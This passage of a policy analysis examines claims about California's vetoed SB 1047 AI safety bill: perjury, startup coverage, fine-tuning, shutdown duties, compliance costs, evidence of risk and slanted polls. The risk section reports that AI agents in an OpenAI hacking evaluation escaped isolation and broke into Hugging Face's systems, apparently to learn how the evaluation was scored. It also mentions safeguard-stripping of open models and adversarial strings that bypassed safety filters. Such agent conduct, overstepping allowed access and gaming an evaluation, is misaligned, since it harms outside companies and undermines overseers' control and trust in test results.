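The bill did create a risk of prosecution. The legislature's lawyers noted in their digest of the April text that the bill would expand the crime of perjury, and Chamber of Progress pointed out that perjury carries up to four years in prison.

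In California, as Brookings explained, a person commits perjury only by declaring that something is true while knowing that it is false. An officer who failed to foresee how criminals would use a model would therefore not have committed perjury. The early June text of the bill also protected developers who claimed the limited duty exemption by an honest mistake, as long as they reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until they met the bill's other duties.

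a16z conceded in August that perjury requires willfulness and made a narrower argument. Officers would have to swear to judgments, such as the size of the harms a model might reasonably cause, and might face charges for leaving out an unlikely one. This is a better argument than YC's, because an investigation is frightening and expensive even if it comes to nothing. Brookings also acknowledged warnings that an ambitious prosecutor could abuse the clause. Still, a prosecutor would have had to prove that the officer knew the statement was false.

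YC's claim was therefore false under either June text. a16z was right that the bill would impose criminal liability "in some cases", but Lovely fairly complained that the firm left out that only people who lied to the government would face it. After Wiener removed the perjury clause in August, neither claim was true.

In a newspaper article that Chamber of Progress quoted, Ball imagined a hacker who asks a model to write a phishing email, then uses the email to break into a wastewater plant. He thought the developer might face a perjury investigation, which he compared to prosecuting Ford because someone used a Mustang in a bank heist. The example works better as a warning about civil liability, since a well-written email doesn't make the developer's certification a lie.

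As a warning about civil liability, it pointed to a weakness in the late June text, which counted harms that a model merely "enabled." The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), counted a cyberattack only if the model carried it out or gave precise instructions for it, and only if the model caused or "materially enabled" the harm. A polite email would probably not have met that test.

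### Startups and universities

Startups had some reason to worry in the spring, before the bill set a minimum cost. By the 3 July version, the bill covered a newly trained model only if it met both the cost test and the computing test, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) explained. That version was current when a16z and Li objected.

a16z nevertheless wrote that early-stage AI startups "routinely exceed" $100 million in training costs. Its evidence was that many startups, including several it had funded, had raised more than that from investors. But the bill counted only the computing used to train a single model. A startup that raises $200 million might spread it over several models, salaries, data and rent, and never train a covered model.

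The firm used the wrong threshold in its other evidence. It wrote that at least three existing models exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. But that threshold applied only to additional training of a model that was already covered. The three models, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4, were new, so their threshold was 10^26. None of them came from a struggling startup, either.

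However, a16z was right that the bill contained no exemption for startups. Wiener (2024) told Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that the bill "does not apply to startups or smaller companies." That was a good description of its likely effect, but the bill itself applied according to what a model cost, regardless of its developer's age or size. A new company with 20 employees would have had a developer's duties if it spent $101 million on computing for one large model. Under SB 53, the successor bill, the main duties did depend on company size. They applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

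The claim that the bill covered academics was weaker still. Few if any university laboratories could spend $100 million on computing for one model. The bill also applied only to a "person," which it defined as individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organizations, so it may not have covered the University of California, a public body, at all. None of this affects Li's argument about access to open models.

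### Any fine-tuning

a16z also claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs," and that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law.

The first half of this was literally correct on 2 August. The July text set a minimum of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning but no minimum cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, however, 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, so a startup adapting a model for a few thousand dollars was far below the threshold.

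The lack of a minimum cost for fine-tuning could have become a problem later. a16z compared the bill to export controls from the 1990s, which restricted computers by speed alone and would catch today's smartphones. The comparison fails for newly trained models, because the $100 million test would have excluded models that became cheap to train. The comparison was reasonable for fine-tuning until Wiener added the $10 million minimum in August. At the price above, that minimum would have made no difference until computing became about three times cheaper, when it would have started to protect companies.

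The second half of a16z's claim was wrong. The bill extended to "covered model derivatives," which included slightly modified copies, but its duties fell on the developer, meaning whoever trained the covered model or fine-tuned it past the threshold. Including derivatives made the original developer responsible for more, without making everyone who altered a copy a developer.

The early June text gave fine-tuners more reason for concern. It defined a developer as anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, though it excluded people who built applications on models they got elsewhere. Assembly staff replaced that definition in the amendments of 18 June.

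The final text appears to contain a drafting error in its definition of a derivative. The clause on lightly fine-tuned copies included only those whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded most cheaply altered copies, including many with their safeguards removed. Developers still had to explain in their protocols how their tests dealt with the risks of later modification, so the error might not have mattered much, but lawyers could have disputed what the clause meant.

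### Full shutdown and open models

Li, a16z and others said the shutdown duty would devastate open-source AI, although Assembly staff said on 18 June that it covered only models under a developer's control.

Before that day's amendments, the duty covered copies on computers that the developer or the operator of a computing cluster controlled. It excluded models released under a license that the developer granted to everyone without separate negotiation, which describes the usual open-source license. CalChamber complained that this exclusion was hard to interpret, and staff rewrote the definition to make it simpler. In the new version, a full shutdown meant stopping any of three things:

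- the training of a covered model
- a covered model
- all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer

Brookings found the wording ambiguous because only the third item mentioned control. Staff had introduced the ambiguity while trying to clarify the duty.

The staff's reading was still more plausible. The bill counted an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so a downloaded copy fell under the third item, with its limit on control. If the second item had also covered every downloaded copy, that limit would have been pointless for unmodified copies. Courts also consult legislative history when a law is unclear, as a16z noted elsewhere in its letter. The bill's history included a committee analysis that explained the amendment's purpose.

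But a court could still have adopted the less plausible reading, and a company can't recall a model once it has published it. Staff should not have told developers that they had nothing to worry about. On 11 August, Wiener told Lofgren that the bill was "clear" on the point. Within days he announced amendments that added the words "controlled by a developer" to the second item. a16z had claimed just as confidently that the duty applied to all covered models, whoever controlled them, which was a possible reading until the amendments ruled it out.

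a16z had two further objections. It said that developers would have to build a kill switch into every model, because they could not know before training whether a model would be covered. This is unconvincing, since few companies begin a $100 million training run without a budget. It also warned that hackers could exploit kill switches. Staff had partly answered this in June by letting developers build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, so the model itself would not need one.

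The greater threat to open models came from the duty of care. Brookings reported that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore find that a company had been careless to release a dangerous model openly. Negligence law already created some of this risk, but SB 1047 would have added a specific duty and let the attorney general enforce it. That might have led companies to publish fewer of their largest models. It would not have ended open-source AI, most of which costs far less than $100 million to train.

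### Three companies under the final text

The bill's final text is enough to work out what three hypothetical companies would have owed. The costs below are for computing alone, at average market prices.

| Company | Cost of computing | Covered? | Largest first penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup training its own model | $20 million | No | None |
| Firm training its own model | $150 million | Yes, if it uses more than 10^26 operations | $15 million |
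| Firm fine-tuning a covered model | $12 million | Only if it uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations | $1.2 million |

The startup doesn't meet the cost test, so its number of operations doesn't matter. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the second firm's $150 million buys 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which is enough to meet the operations test. If $60 million of that had gone to salaries and data, the firm would have spent only $90 million on computing and would have had no duties as a developer under the bill.

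The third firm's $12 million passes the cost test for fine-tuning, but at the same price it buys only 1.2 × 10^25 operations, less than half the number required. The firm would have become a developer only if the price had been 40 cents or less per 10^18 operations. Otherwise the company that trained the original model would have remained responsible for the fine-tuned version.

The $1.2 million figure depends on a court counting only the cost of the fine-tuning. The bill based the penalty on the computing "used to train the covered model," and a prosecutor might have argued that this included the original training. If the original training had cost $150 million, the maximum penalty would have been $16.2 million. Counting only the fine-tuning seems the more natural reading, because the bill treated heavy fine-tuning as the initial training of a new covered model.

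These penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat, so a company whose only violation was filing a bad protocol would not have owed the 10 percent penalty. The attorney general could still have sued for other remedies.

A developer could also lose more than the penalty, because the attorney general could seek damages, punitive damages and legal fees. After a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage, the second firm's $15 million penalty might have been the smallest part of what it owed. Opponents who stressed the 10 and 30 percent penalties and supporters who pointed out how modest they were both left out this larger liability.

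### The Encina study

The main economic study of the bill is the consulting firm Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a six-page slide report dated 12 August. The firm concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or leave the state. CalChamber repeated this conclusion in an alert to its readers.

Neither the study nor the alert names who paid for the work. CalChamber hosts the full text on its website, which suggests a connection but does not prove that CalChamber commissioned the study. Because an opponent of the bill was using the study as evidence, readers should have known who commissioned it.

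The study's larger problem is that nothing in it supports its conclusion. Encina Advisors did not estimate how many companies would leave, how many jobs would go with them or how likely either was. It said the loss was difficult to quantify because the industry was young, and instead described how much California had to lose. For example, companies in the San Francisco Bay Area had received $27.4 billion in AI startup funding in 2023, or 52.6 percent of the world total, but the size of the industry does not show how it would react to a law.

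The job figures don't measure the AI industry either. Encina Advisors used a federal category for research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, because companies like OpenAI and Anthropic fall into it. The category had 111,259 jobs in California in 2023, and the firm estimated that these workers paid $1.86 billion in state income tax. But the category also includes many laboratories that have nothing to do with AI. CalChamber called it "just one AI-related sector," which makes the figure sound like an undercount.

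Without an estimate of how many people would leave, the tax figure could support almost any conclusion. California would lose about $19 million a year in income tax if 1 percent of these workers left, and about $930 million if half of them did.

Encina Advisors also made an arithmetic error. It wrote that the state's capital gains tax revenue had risen from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion in ten years, "a 32% increase," but the increase is about 132 percent. The mistake appears twice in the study, and CalChamber copied it. It understates the growth, so it did not help the opponents' case, but it suggests that nobody checked the figures carefully. The revenue also came from capital gains of every kind, not just from AI, as Encina Advisors acknowledged.

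The study based its claim that startups faced uncertainty on Midha's June interview with his own firm, a16z, so it was not an independent source on that point. It repeated his questions about what counted towards the $100 million, which the June text had largely settled.

Encina Advisors made a stronger case about established companies. It cited 2023 research in which strings of unreadable text bypassed the safeguards of several leading models. A developer might therefore struggle to show that its safeguards would hold. The bill required only reasonable precautions, but nobody knew how a court would judge a safeguard that researchers had already broken.

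The study also did not discuss Wiener's point that the duties depended on doing business in California, so moving to Texas would not have avoided them. Wiener told Lofgren that similar predictions about the state's privacy law had "consistently proven false," but he offered no data. a16z's examples of companies moving or expanding elsewhere, such as Tesla and Apple, were no better as evidence, because none of those decisions was a response to AI safety rules. a16z also argued that California was already losing ground in technology, while Encina Advisors argued that the state dominated the AI industry.

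### How light was "light touch"?

Supporters often called the bill "light-touch." *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* described it as "light-touch, common-sense legislation," and in *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought it was the best light-touch bill anyone was going to get. Wiener told Lofgren that the bill's requirements were "modest and straightforward."

Compared with licensing, this was fair. Wiener mentioned that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had once recommended licensing to Congress.

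But the final text still demanded a good deal of work. Besides hiring an auditor and sending the attorney general a statement of compliance every year, a developer had to:

- write a protocol with nine required elements, review it every year and publish a redacted copy
- record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them
- publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report
- run an anonymous reporting system for employees and contractors, with at least monthly updates to anyone who had used it

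A company with $100 million for computing could afford this, but it would probably have needed several full-time staff. "Light touch" is also too vague to test precisely. In 2025, Assembly staff used it for SB 53, which they described as much narrower than SB 1047. If the phrase fits both bills, readers can infer little from it about what either would cost.

Wiener gave Lofgren no figure for the cost of testing or compliance. He relied instead on the testing promises that large developers had already made to the White House and at the Seoul summit. If developers kept those promises, the bill's extra cost would have been mostly audits, paperwork and legal risk, but the bill would also have added less safety. It would have improved safety most at companies that were not keeping their promises, and it would also have cost those companies the most. Supporters tended to mention the low cost for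 companies that kept their promises and the safety benefits from regulating those that did not.

They also said little about indirect costs. The final text would have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to its customers. This would have protected customers, but developers left with the risk would probably have charged more for access to their models, and startups would have paid part of the increase. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and keep records for seven years. They would have passed some of that cost on to customers too.

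a16z raised another such cost when it warned that startups could suddenly lose a model they depended on if a court ordered its developer to shut it down. Such an order would have been rare, since it required actual harm or an imminent threat under the text a16z was discussing. But a startup with a product built on that model would have had no say in the matter. The claim that SB 1047 had no effect on startups was therefore wrong, even though few if any of them would have had to write a protocol.

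### Later estimates

By 2025, there were official cost estimates for some comparable rules. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, examined a proposed federal rule that would require companies with very large models or computing clusters to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected at most 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Rinehart calculated that this came to 333 hours per company. This is a minimum, because if only five companies had to report, each would need 1,000 hours.

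Three trade associations told the department that its estimate was far too low. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, although her business gave her no obvious expertise in training large models.

Rinehart then asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours for the first year.

| Source | Hours per company | Cost at $100.61 an hour |
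|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 280 | about $28,000 |
| Commerce Department, divided among 15 companies | 333 | about $34,000 |
| Grok | 380 | about $38,000 |
| Claude | 1,140 | about $115,000 |

The hourly rate is the one that California's economists used for lawyers in a separate study of privacy rules. Rinehart concluded that the chatbots "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than officials did, but ChatGPT's figure for this rule was lower than the official one. The highest chatbot estimate was four times the lowest. He called all the estimates "heroic" and offered the chatbots' answers as a gut check, and they are not reliable enough to be used for much more.

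Official estimates also have a poor record. Rinehart cited a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office found one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

Even the payments executive's upper figure is less than 1 percent of the $100 million that a developer would have had to spend on a model for SB 1047 to cover it. Paperwork on that scale seems unlikely to drive a company out of California. But the federal rule would only have required reports, while SB 1047 would also have required safeguards and audits and exposed developers to damages after a catastrophe. Its full cost would therefore have been higher, though these figures don't show by how much.

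Rinehart also discussed California's estimates for its new privacy rules, which put the first-year cost of risk assessments at up to $354 million. That total covers 52,326 businesses at $6,768 each. SB 1047 would have applied to a handful of companies, each with much larger costs, so neither the total nor the average can be used to estimate the bill's cost.

Rinehart did not estimate the cost of SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, another law for developers of the largest models. An estimate for SB 53 would be the more useful comparison, because SB 53 had the same author as SB 1047 and concerned many of the same companies. It would still understate SB 1047's cost, since SB 53 relied mainly on transparency and the largest potential cost of SB 1047 was liability.

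## Testing the claims about risk

SB 1047's burdens were justified only if the bill would have made a catastrophe less likely. That depended on three claims: AI models could cause or enable critical harm, models able to do so would arrive soon, and the bill would reduce the danger. People could accept one claim and reject another. For example, someone might expect AI to help terrorists make a biological weapon one day but doubt that a developer's safety protocol would stop them.

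### What supporters said in 2024

Supporters warned about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and AI systems that escape human control. They were more certain that these harms were possible than about when they might happen. Senator Scott Wiener's office told the press that the most powerful models could pose serious dangers in the future if companies developed them recklessly.

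In April, Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee that current models did not yet have hazardous capabilities. He said safety tests by developers and independent auditors showed "warning signs" that much larger models might have them, but the passage that staff quoted does not identify the tests. In June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection judged it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and they also cited no test.

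Bengio and colleagues, the four professors who wrote to Newsom in August, went further and called the risks "probable and significant enough" to make safety testing necessary. They gave no numbers, so "probable" could have meant more likely than not or just too likely to ignore. They also wrote that striking out the bill's basic measures would be a historic mistake, and predicted that this would become "even more evident within a year," when companies released their next models.

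Some supporters made the danger sound closer than Senator Scott Wiener did. After the veto, Wiener's office quoted Encode Justice as saying that AI systems might "soon" shut down the power grid, disrupt the financial system or create biological weapons. KQED reported Calvin as saying that generative AI "is capable of" enabling attacks on infrastructure, though the reporter may have chosen the present tense.

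Supporters also disagreed about how much the bill had to do with loss of control. Wiener told Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that risks like those in the *Terminator* films were not the bill's focus. But the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had praised it as a framework for facing "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems," and the four professors warned about AI agents that act without human direction. The bill's definition of critical harm included damage by a model acting largely on its own. Wiener was right that the bill didn't depend on a threat of extinction, but loss of control was part of it.

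His letter to Lofgren contained the fullest evidence that any supporter gave her:

- Bloomberg had reported that, according to national security experts, advanced models were fast approaching a dangerous level of skill in building biological weapons.
- One expert who had tested a model intensively said such tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" in a year.
- Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expected that models would soon be able to create novel pathogens.
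- OpenAI and Anthropic had both named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their own models, and a federal standards agency advised developers to test for it.

This was good evidence that well-informed people were worried and that models were improving. But Wiener described no experiment comparing people who had a model's help with people who did not, the most direct way to find out whether the help matters. He offered less evidence on cyberattacks than on biology, relying mainly on President Biden's executive order and the general concern of security experts.

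### The critics' best case

In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating harmful weapons. Wiener replied with evidence of what models might soon be able to do. Both could be right, since an ability can grow for years before anyone uses it to cause harm.

After the veto, Lofgren said in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (2024) that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data." It was reasonable in 2024 to ask for more measurements of models' abilities, which researchers can make before a disaster. Data on mass casualties, if that is what she meant, would come too late to be useful.

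She also argued that nobody yet had standard tests for determining with confidence whether a model could cause critical harm. Wiener answered that the companies' promises in Seoul and draft federal guidance showed that standards were forming, and that legislators who waited for complete clarity would never act. Unreliable tests weaken both sides' case, however, because a developer can't use them to show that its model is either dangerous or safe.

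The critics' doubts about computing power as a measure of risk were stronger. The coalition led by CalChamber told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill equated a model's size with its risk, and so covered harmless large models and missed dangerous small ones. Wiener partly supported them when he explained that a model's average performance is predictably related to the computing used to train it, but that its performance on any single task is less predictable. Computing power is therefore a less reliable guide to whether a model can design a pathogen or break into a power company's network.

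The threshold was therefore a sensible way to choose which models to test, but a poor guide to which ones were dangerous. Regulators also disagreed on where to set it. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the European Union had chosen 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure.

Lofgren also complained that the bill largely left out harms that AI was already causing, and listed misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. Wiener replied that Congress often combines proposals in one package, but California's legislature considers them one at a time. It had begun the session with more than 50 bills on AI, and about 30 were still pending. He described nine of them, including bills on election deepfakes, labels for AI-generated content and automated decisions. His answer was a good defense of SB 1047's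 narrow scope, but it didn't address her complaint about jobs and the environment, which none of the nine bills dealt with.

The most dismissive critics called the whole subject science fiction. In April, Chamber of Progress told senators that the bill made developers write "speculative fiction" about threats with "no basis in reality." In August, its technology policy director, Todd O'Boyle, said the bill had more in common with *Blade Runner* or *The Terminator* than with the real world. Legislators cannot judge how likely an event is from its resemblance to a film. KQED pointed out that many of the prominent figures dismissing these worries had raised safety concerns themselves.

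Bengio and colleagues replied that if the risks were fictional, companies should have no trouble accepting responsibility for them. That doesn't follow either, because a company would have to pay for protocols and audits whether or not its model was dangerous.

### Arguing past each other

Chamber of Progress denied that the threats were real, and Lofgren doubted the evidence for them. Other critics mainly doubted that the bill would work. Ng told KQED, "I don't think this bill will make AI safer," arguing that it regulated hypothetical risks of the technology and not concrete risks of its uses. In its August letter to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Andreessen Horowitz accepted that he wanted to protect Californians but said the bill would "not achieve its intended goals."

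To answer that objection, supporters had to explain how the bill would change what developers did, rather than give more evidence that AI is dangerous. Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, argued that turning voluntary promises into legal duties would "level the competitive playing field," so a careful company would not lose business to a careless one. He also expected the bill to encourage research into AI safety. Both effects are plausible, but he had no example of a similar AI law that had produced them.

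### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

The case that AI could cause serious harm through cyberattacks has become much stronger since the veto. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which is above "High" on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI was rating its own product, and companies can benefit from making their models sound powerful. But such a rating also invites restrictions, and OpenAI limited access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

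In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its investigation of an intrusion that July. OpenAI had been running a cybersecurity evaluation with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Although the agents were supposed to be isolated, hundreds of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR thought their main aim was probably to learn how the evaluation was scored.

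OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, so the intrusion does not show that an ordinary chatbot would attack a company unprompted. But in 2024 Chamber of Progress included "computer models spun out of control" among the scenarios it considered baseless, and the unauthorized attack on a real company by hundreds of AI agents is a small-scale example of that scenario.

The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. In 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted a report by the working group that Li helped lead after the veto. The report referred to evidence that models contribute to chemical and biological risks. Li had opposed SB 1047, so legislators had less reason to suspect the group of repeating the sponsors' arguments.

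A randomized trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, gives more reason for doubt. They studied 153 novices in a biology laboratory and found no significant gain from AI help. Wiener's letter lacked an experiment close to this kind. The result counts against the idea that the models of that time had put difficult laboratory work within a beginner's reach. It doesn't show that AI is harmless, because a trial of that size can miss a modest effect, the models dated from mid-2025, and trained biologists might get more out of them.

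The later evidence is strongest on cyberattacks, where Wiener had offered the least evidence, and more mixed on biology, where he had offered the most. It also supports the professors' view that some of these dangers might be years away, not decades, at least for cyberattacks. It gives less support to their prediction about the following year, because the intrusion and OpenAI's rating both came about two years after their letter. Neither shows that the veto was a mistake.

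### Has anyone seen a critical harm?

As of October 2026, no publicly known event appears to meet the bill's definition of critical harm. The intrusion into Hugging Face is a useful test because a model carried out the attack itself. The requirements below come from the final text that the California Legislature passed.

| Kind of critical harm | What the bill required | The Hugging Face intrusion |
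|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Mass casualties | No such weapon |
| Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | Probably not critical infrastructure; no known damage on that scale |
| Model acting with limited human oversight | The same scale of harm, through conduct that would be a crime if a human did it | The conduct probably fits, but the scale does not |
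| Other grave harm to public safety | Comparable severity | Not comparable |

The conduct probably fits the third row only because the legislature changed the wording. The June text covered only serious or violent felonies, which would probably have excluded most hacking. The final text covered any crime in the Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

A developer's other duties had a lower threshold. The bill defined an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in certain ways, such as a model acting without a user's request or a critical failure of the developer's controls. If the bill covered the models involved, OpenAI would probably have had to report the intrusion to the attorney general, though its lawyers might have argued that the intrusion revealed a risk without increasing it.

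### Would the bill have helped?

The intrusion also shows why SB 1047 might not have worked even if the danger was real. The bill's strongest rule banned using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but it exempted "reasonable evaluation," and OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation. The attorney general would have had to argue that an evaluation was unreasonable if agents could attack another company from it.

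The duties that began before training, such as writing a safety and security protocol, might have led OpenAI to isolate its agents better. Or the protocol might only have described the isolation that OpenAI already thought it had. A shutdown switch would have helped only if someone had noticed the attack in time to use it.

Even if Newsom had signed the bill, its effect on catastrophes would have been hard to measure. Suppose the chance of a critical harm over ten years was 10 percent without the bill and 8 percent with it. That would be a large benefit, but the most likely result in both cases would be no critical harm. Ten years without one would therefore be weak evidence that the law had worked.

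Researchers could have looked for smaller effects instead, such as whether developers tested their models more thoroughly or reported incidents sooner. The mandatory outside audits would have given them some of the data, but the bill was vetoed before any took place.

SB 53 can't show whether the claims about SB 1047 were right. The version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee considered in 2025 required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model, but did not require them to have that ability. SB 53 also lacked the broad liability that supporters of SB 1047 had expected to make developers more careful. If SB 53 has little effect on safety, supporters of SB 1047 can say it was too weak to be a fair test, and if it works well, opponents can say California never needed the stricter bill.

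## Rival opinion polls and the jointly written survey

Both sides also claimed that the public agreed with them. Between May and September 2024, polls of Californians put support for SB 1047 at 28 to 77 percent. The pollsters' margins of error were only about 2 to 5 points, too small to explain that range. Much of the difference came from the questions, most of which advocates wrote.

The Action Fund paid for the first poll, whose results appear in David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce commissioned the only poll with more opponents than supporters. Rosenblatt (2024) reported the Chamber poll's results for the polling firm Bold Decision in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. Neither memo names its poll's client.

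The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, ran four polls. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gives the full questions from the July poll, and the AI Policy Institute's *Poll* covers the one from early August. The American Prospect reported the result of a third, released later that month. The AI Policy Institute's director, Daniel Colson, wrote the questions for the fourth with Dean Ball, an opponent of the bill, and the institute published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

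Two more polls came out in September. One of the bill's co-sponsors polled voters nationwide for Economic Security Project's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), and researchers at three universities published USC's *State poll* (2024). A dash in the table means the published account included no figure.

| Sponsor | Dates in 2024 | Sample | What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
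| Action Fund | 18–22 May | 800 likely voters, by phone and online | Safety duties and possible catastrophes | 77% | – |
| AI Policy Institute | 9 July | 1,000 Californians, online | Both sides' arguments | 59% | 20% |
| AI Policy Institute | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters, online | Both sides' arguments | 65% | 25% |
| California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters, online | A new agency, fines and lost jobs | 28% | 46% |
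| AI Policy Institute | Released by 28 August | – | Safety tests and liability; both sides' arguments | 70% | – |
| Economic Security Project | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide, online | The Action Fund's text with a new opening | 78% | 12% |
| AI Policy Institute, with Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters, online | Both sides' arguments, in jointly written words | 62% | 25% |
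| Three universities | 12–25 September | 1,685 likely voters | Described in the release as a bill requiring safety measures | 56.9% | 14.7% |

### The Chamber's question

Before the Chamber's respondents were asked about SB 1047, they read that California had long been a leader in innovation and that, according to unnamed experts, AI could bring the state up to 11 million new jobs within five years. California had only about 18 million jobs at the time. The pollster then asked how important it was for the state to lead the AI industry, and 80 percent called it very or somewhat important.

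The next question described the bill in four claims.

| Claim, in paraphrase | The bill during the poll |
|---|---|
| A new state agency would determine how companies can develop AI models | The bill included the Frontier Model Division, but developers chose their own tests and safeguards |
| Small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines | A developer's duties began at about $100 million of computing for a new model, or roughly $30 million for adapting one |
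| Companies would owe the fines for not carrying out orders from state bureaucrats | The penalties were for breaking duties set out in the bill, and the attorney general had to sue |
| Some say that burdensome rules like these would drive companies, investment and jobs away | Opponents did say this, but the question gave no reply from supporters |

The phrases "small startup companies" and "state bureaucrats" probably influenced respondents the most. They made a rule for the richest developers sound like a way for officials to fine people who could not afford it. The question also did not mention safety, testing, weapons or cyberattacks, so anyone who learned about the bill from it had almost no reason to support it. Because every respondent read the same text, the results can't show how many points each phrase shifted the outcome.

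A spokesperson for the Chamber told The American Prospect that the question came directly from language in the bill about financial penalties. The bill did contain penalties, but the Chamber wrote its own description of who would pay them and for what. The question was also out of date by the time the Chamber promoted the result, just before the final floor votes, because Wiener had removed the Frontier Model Division. Politico's California newsletter reported the result before the Chamber had published the questions.

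Rosenblatt then claimed more than his data showed. His summary reported that voters "express great concern" that laws such as SB 1047 would hurt innovation, jobs and the economy. He didn't ask voters about that concern in any of the five questions he published, but had introduced it himself in the wording of the question.

### Was it a push poll?

To pollsters, a "push poll" is a campaign tactic disguised as a survey. Callers pose as researchers to spread damaging claims about a candidate or a measure to as many voters as they can reach. They ask few questions and often don't analyze the answers.

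The Chamber's poll was not a push poll. Bold Decision interviewed about a thousand people in a state with more than 20 million registered voters, far too few to move public opinion, and it tabulated their answers. Wiener was therefore wrong to call the wording a "manipulative push poll question," though it was manipulative.

The poll was closer to a message test, in which a campaign gives voters one-sided arguments to find out which arguments work. Campaigns of all kinds do this privately, but the Chamber was wrong to publish the result as a measure of what Californians thought of the bill.

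Teri Olle, whose organization co-sponsored the bill, pointed out that even this wording did not produce a majority against it. That is true, but the poll offered a "neutral" option, which 26 percent of respondents chose, making a majority harder for either side to reach.

### The supporters' questions

The Action Fund's poll in May was one-sided as well. Respondents read that companies building the most powerful AI systems would have to test them before release. They also read that if the tests showed a system could be used to shut down the power grid, disrupt the financial system or create biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the attorney general. The question contained no argument against the proposal and left out the new state office and the perjury clause then in the bill.

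The phrase "if testing shows" leads respondents to imagine a system already known to be dangerous, and few would refuse safeguards for that. The dispute was largely about unclear test results and who should pay if a developer got them wrong. The bill did require tests and safeguards, so this question was selective rather than partly false like the Chamber's.

Support rose to 82 percent after the pollster gave respondents more information about the bill's main provisions. The Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) *AI Safety Newsletter #40* attributed the higher figure to "recent polling," without mentioning in that sentence that CAIS's own lobbying arm had paid for the poll. The sponsors later listed "77% of California voters" in the coalition behind the bill, next to unions and professors. That figure came from a poll of 800 people, 77 percent of whom approved of a one-paragraph description of the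 bill.

The national poll in September reused that paragraph almost word for word. Economic Security Project's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) disclosed that a co-sponsor had commissioned the poll, but presented the result as consistent with the May poll. Polls that use the same question tend to get similar results, so the second adds little. The 80 percent in the headline came from a follow-up question on whether Newsom should sign the bill, which had no "not sure" option. Without that option, the favorable share rose by two points and the unfavorable share by eight.

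The AI Policy Institute tried harder to be fair. Its July question described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken "appropriate precautions." The question then included supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, along with opponents' warnings about harm to innovation, red tape, companies leaving the state, and a burden that would fall hardest on small and open-source developers.

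In the survey question, opponents accused the bill's supporters of "fear mongering," while supporters said nothing rude about opponents. Some critics, including Chamber of Progress, did talk like that, but it was not their best argument, and it made them sound less reasonable than the supporters. The question left out their main objection, that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI, not the models themselves. It was also awkward for respondents who worried about innovation but didn't think anyone was fear mongering.

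The AI Policy Institute was less fair to Anthropic in August. It reported that only 17 percent of voters agreed with a position it attributed to Anthropic, that the bill should hold companies liable only after a catastrophe. Anthropic had asked for a milder change, which, as the Center for AI Safety explained in its newsletter, would have kept civil penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. Colson nevertheless announced an "undeniable public mandate" for the version that technology companies "haven't gotten their hands on." Within two weeks, Wiener made several of the changes Anthropic wanted, and in September 62 percent of voters supported the amended bill.

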